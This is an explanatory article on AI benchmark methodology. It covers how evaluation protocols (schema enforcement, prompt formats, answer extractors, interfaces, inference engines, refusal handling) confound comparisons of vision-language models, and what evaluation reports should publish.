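Some models accept a JSON schema and others don't, so a benchmark may read one model's answers from an enforced JSON field and another's from free text. If the two scores differ by 3 points, part of the gap may come from the models and part from the protocol. The protocol is everything besides the model that affects the score: the prompt, output format, decoding settings, extractor and rule for missing answers. Adding more questions wouldn't separate the two parts, because the evaluator has tested each model under only one protocol.

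### A benchmark with mixed protocols

In *PUMA*, Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks in Polish. One of the benchmark's nine categories, structured extraction, has 100 document images and asks for JSON that fits a schema. Every request includes the schema as a parameter, and most providers enforce it. For models that don't support the parameter, the researchers also put the schema in the prompt.

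This is a milder case than comparing JSON with free text, because every model has to return JSON and the same program scores it. But enforcement keeps some models from writing invalid JSON, while the others score zero whenever they write it. The results tables don't show which models had enforcement.

The table shows four open-weight models. The strict score is the share of tasks with every field right, and the soft score is the average share of matching fields. Invalid JSON gets zero on both.

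| Model | Document questions | Extraction, strict | Extraction, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 70% | 59% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78% | 35% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 39% | 23% | 82.3% |

The largest Qwen model leads Gemma by 8 points on questions about documents but trails it by 24 on extraction. Dadas and colleagues explain low extraction scores by noting that even a minor error in the JSON structure makes a reply fail. Invalid JSON can explain only part of this gap, because Qwen's average soft score of 89.5% means that at most 10 of its 100 replies were invalid. Even if all 10 were otherwise perfect, correcting their JSON would raise its strict score only to 45%, still 14 points behind Gemma.

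By the same reasoning, Qwen3.5-35B could have had up to 32 invalid replies, so its result is much less certain. Its soft score is 14 points below that of a much smaller model in the same family, possibly because many of its replies failed as a whole. A parse rate would help show whether they did, but the results tables don't include one.

The schema and the number of attempts also varied between models. OpenAI's interface didn't accept a list at the top level of a schema, so OpenAI's models received a schema with the list inside an extra object. When a reasoning model got stuck in a loop and returned nothing, the software retried at a higher temperature (which makes sampling more random) until it got a valid reply. The retry rule was the same for every model, but it mostly gave extra attempts to small Qwen and Gemma models.

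### Running each model both ways

An evaluator can separate the model from the protocol with a crossed design, which tests every model that allows it under both protocols on the same random subset of questions. These four accuracies are invented:

| | Free text | Enforced schema | Effect of the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 78% | 72% | −6 points |
| Model Y | 75% | 74% | −1 point |
| X's lead over Y | +3 points | −2 points | |

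A mixed benchmark that read X from JSON and Y from free text would report 72% and 75%, so Y would appear to lead by 3 points. If A is accuracy, S the schema and F free text, that gap splits into two parts:

$$A_{X,S} - A_{Y,F} = (A_{X,F} - A_{Y,F}) + (A_{X,S} - A_{X,F})$$

With the numbers above, −3 = 3 + (−6). Model X is 3 points better in free text, but the schema costs it 6.

The difference between the two leads is the interaction between model and protocol:

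$$(A_{X,S} - A_{Y,S}) - (A_{X,F} - A_{Y,F}) = -2 - 3 = -5$$

Here the higher-scoring model changes with the protocol, so the evaluator should report the gap under each protocol instead of a single ranking. If the interaction were zero, the schema would change both scores equally and the gap would be the same under either protocol.

The subset has to be fairly large to measure an interaction. Suppose it has 1,000 questions, and the schema changes the verdict on 14% of them for X and 9% for Y. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the interaction of −5 points has a 95% margin of about ±2.9 points. With 200 questions, the margin would be about ±6.6 points, so the interaction could be due to chance. Even with 1,000 questions, the individual leads of 3 and 2 points may be within sampling error.

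If Model Y can't run with an enforced schema, the evaluator should rank the models by a protocol that both can use and report Model X's schema score separately. A format request works because it needs no special support. Dadas and colleagues could rerun the 100 extraction tasks with the schema only in the prompt for every model. That would take 100 more requests for each model that supports schemas and would show how much enforcement helped it.

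The crossed table should also include refusal rates, and the subset should contain some questions that can't be answered from the image, because an enum can raise accuracy while removing correct abstentions (see the section on refusals).

### One protocol for all, or the best one for each?

The NAAIMES guide advises evaluators to score every model's output by the same criteria, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires. A model's results with an unsuitable prompt give little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

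Verma similarly distinguishes two legitimate kinds of comparison. Giving every model the same prompt text makes the comparison controlled, while giving each model the chat template it was trained with shows how the models perform as people would deploy them.

When each invented model uses its better protocol, X leads Y by 78% to 75%. When both use the schema, Y leads X by 74% to 72%. A company whose software accepts only schema-valid JSON should choose by the schema scores. A researcher who wants to know how well each model can read images under favourable conditions should use the best protocol for each.

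The best-protocol approach can inflate scores if the evaluator chooses the protocol using the same questions as the final score, because some of the winning protocol's advantage will be luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends separate sets of questions and suggests, as a starting point, 2–5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

On a small benchmark, this leaves few questions for the final score. With 1,000 questions, only 200–300 would remain, and an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 5 to 6 points. NAAIMES notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. The evaluator should also try the same number of protocols for each model. Otherwise, a developer could tune the prompt for its own model much more than for a competitor's.

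A toolkit can mix shared and model-specific prompt templates. VLMEvalKit uses one template for all models by default, but OpenCompass encourages developers to add their own. A results table should therefore list the template used for each model.

### How much other parts of the protocol matter

Changing only the prompt format can change how models rank. In *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave seven VLMs the same questions in 48 formats, which combined four kinds of option label (such as A/B/C/D and 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the labels and three ways of separating the options. On one benchmark of general-knowledge questions about photographs, changing the format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points.

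Part of this effect probably comes from how answers were extracted. The researchers limited each reply to the number of tokens the option labels needed and counted an answer as valid only if it was one of the listed labels. A model that started with "The answer is" would have hit the limit before giving its choice. When the labels were numbers, the share of valid answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 fell as low as 0%. Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL always gave a valid label, and each model's accuracy stayed within about 3 points of its average whichever labels or punctuation the prompt used. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would make the models with low parse rates appear to have poor vision.

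The interface used to reach a model can also affect its measured accuracy. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical text-only prompts to seven commercial systems through both the API, which programs use, and the chatbot website. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and agreement between repeated runs of the same question was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap between the two interfaces was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

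Extraction is unlikely to explain these gaps. The researchers converted the website's replies to plain text and used the same extraction and scoring process for both routes. This process found an answer in 99.9% of replies. But providers don't reveal which model version answers on their websites, so the two routes may have used slightly different models. Adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gaps. An API score is therefore an imperfect estimate of what a chatbot user would get, and one table shouldn't mix the two routes.

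The software that runs an open-weight model can matter even more. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one text-only model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five inference engines, even with the same weights, prompts, decoding settings, numerical precision and hardware. Some of the variation came from default settings that an evaluator could correct.

Retraining a model also changes its score. SR (2025), in *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks*, trained five copies of LLaVA-1.5 with different random seeds and tested them on a range of image benchmarks. The standard deviation was usually 0.2–0.4 points, but it reached 4.2 on a test with 76 questions. Scores still varied when the seed was the same: five copies of InternVL2.5-2B fine-tuned with one seed had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on ScienceQA, a test with 4,241 questions.

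These figures matter most for claims about training methods. SR notes that papers often credit a design change with a gain of 0.5 to 1 point, which retraining the same design could produce by chance on some benchmarks. The experiment didn't measure how much scores vary when a finished model is run repeatedly, so its standard deviations can't serve as error bars when comparing two released models.

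The same paper shows that changing the scoring method can matter far more than retraining. SR scored LLaVA-1.5 by the probability of each option's letter and then by the probability of its wording.

| Benchmark | Scored by letter | Scored by wording | Standard deviation across copies, by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 66.4% | 48.6% | 0.3 points |
| ScienceQA | 69.7% | 69.3% | 0.6 points |
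| V* | 37.0% | 48.0% | 1.6 points |

The change lowered accuracy by 18 points on one benchmark and raised it by 11 on another.

Evaluators should keep the models' replies so that they can investigate unexpected results. The paper reports, without explanation, that the mean accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B on ChartQA is 55.7% for copies with different seeds and 79.7% for copies with the same seed. Both standard deviations are below 1 point, and the smaller versions of the model show no such gap. A misprint or a change in the evaluation is a more likely cause than chance, and saved replies could show which.

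### What a benchmark should publish

With the following information, a reader can work out how far a score depends on the protocol:

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Raw replies | Others can test a new extractor or look for refusals without running the models again. |
| Full prompt for each model | Changes to the option labels or the final instruction can move accuracy by tens of points. |
| Schema, and whether software enforced it | Requesting and enforcing a format have separate effects, and a schema may leave no way to decline. |
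| Extractor code and version | Two parsers that follow the same outline can return different letters for one reply. |
| Fallback | An unreadable reply may become a zero, a random guess or the last number in the text. |
| Token limit | Truncation can make a capable model look weak or evasive. |
| Parse rate for each model | An overall average can hide one model whose answers the extractor often misses. |
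| Missing answers by cause | Technical faults and unread answers aren't refusals. |
| Strict and answered-only accuracy | The gap between them shows how much the treatment of missing answers matters. |
| Definition of a refusal | Some definitions include abstentions, partial answers or blocks by a provider's filter. |
| Hand-checked sample with its error rate | The parse rate doesn't reveal wrongly extracted answers. |
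| Scores under a second extractor | They show whether the ranking depends on one set of rules. |

If the prompt, schema, extractor, fallback, token limit and refusal definition are the same for every model, the benchmark needs to state them only once. The results need a row for each model. Here is an invented row for Model X in free text on 1,000 questions:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Answered-only accuracy | Parse rate | Missing answers | Refusal rate | Hand check | Strict accuracy, second extractor |
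|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78.0% | 83.0% | 94.0% | 22 truncated, 17 abstentions, 12 unread answers, 6 policy refusals, 3 failed requests | 2.3% | 3 of 200 misread (1.5%) | 78.9% |

The refusal rate counts abstentions and policy refusals, but not the other 37 missing answers. The second extractor recovered 11 of the 12 unread answers, and 9 of those were right, which raised strict accuracy by 0.9 points. The 22 truncated replies are a bigger source of uncertainty, and the next step would be to try a higher token limit.

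The hand check has its own sampling error. With 3 misread replies out of 200, the true misreading rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 4.3%. If most of the misreadings lowered one model's score, they could account for a 3-point gap between models.

Verma recommends hand-checking a sample that includes correct, incorrect and unparsed cases. Dadas and colleagues read every answer that their rules had marked wrong in the question-answering categories for four models or pairs of models. In 2,400 answers, they found 17 (0.7%) that were acceptable but rejected by the rules, and 42 refusals, 36 of them from OpenAI's models. This is good evidence that the rules rarely reject right answers, but they couldn't have found wrong answers that the rules had accepted, and they didn't check structured extraction, where the protocols differed.

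Dadas and colleagues published scores for specialised models that read text from images, both before and after another model cleaned up their output. The cleanup raised Chandra-OCR-2's soft score from 64.8% to 78.5% and moved it from fifth to second among the 12 specialised models. Readers can see how much the cleanup helped each specialised model, but the general-purpose models didn't get it, so comparisons between the two groups still mix different protocols.

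### What current tools and guidance require

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), labels wrong answers separately from "no answer", which covers empty replies and detected refusals. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, both count as zero and stay in the denominator, so the default accuracy treats missing answers as wrong. The default settings also convert the labels to numbers before calculating the results, which removes the distinction from the summary.

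Evaluators can record a reason for each failure in an optional field, which has standard codes for an invalid format, a refusal and an empty reply. Truncation has no standard code, and a single code covers all refusals, so evaluators who want to separate abstentions from policy refusals have to add their own codes.

Inspect can use different denominators for different models because it leaves an item out of the average if the judge model returns an unreadable verdict, or if scoring fails and the run continues. In UK AISI's example, one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict give an accuracy of 50%. Repeated runs can hide these omissions because, by default, a question with one right answer and one unreadable verdict counts as fully right and doesn't appear in the count of unscored items.

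Testing a second extractor is easy because Inspect can separate generation from scoring. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to save replies without scores and score them later. However, the workflow doesn't require evaluators to publish the second result.

VLMEvalKit offers both exact matching and extraction with a language model, and OpenCompass publishes detailed results and evaluation records. In August 2025, VLMEvalKit's developers changed the functions that read multiple-choice answers so that more replies go to a language model. They report that this slightly raised scores but give no figure in the change log. A model tested before the update may have a small disadvantage against one tested afterwards, so the report should include the version number.

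VLMEvalKit can also cut off a finished reply when saving it to a spreadsheet file, whose cells hold at most 32,767 characters. A long reasoning reply may exceed that limit and lose its ending, which usually contains the answer. Checking the model's token limit wouldn't reveal this truncation. Since a September 2025 update, evaluators have been able to choose a file format without the character limit, but they have to turn it on.

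Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models, and describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The July 2026 NAAIMES guide, which builds on that draft, tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any judge, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and scoring settings. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

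The NAAIMES guide doesn't ask for each model's parse rate or state how to score a missing answer. Its glossary limits refusals to those caused by safeguards, which excludes cases where a model declines because a photograph is too blurred. For large tests, the guide suggests searching for refusal phrases. It asks evaluators to validate language-model scanners against human labels but doesn't explicitly require the same for phrase lists. In *SAFECOT*, the phrase list and an LLM judge ranked models differently.

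Shared result formats could make these records easier to compare. Every Eval Ever, for example, specifies a schema for evaluation data and keeps a community repository of standardised results. For these comparisons, such a format would have to require the parse rate, the causes of missing answers and whether software enforced a schema on the model's replies. If those fields were optional, evaluators could leave them blank for the models whose replies were hardest to parse.
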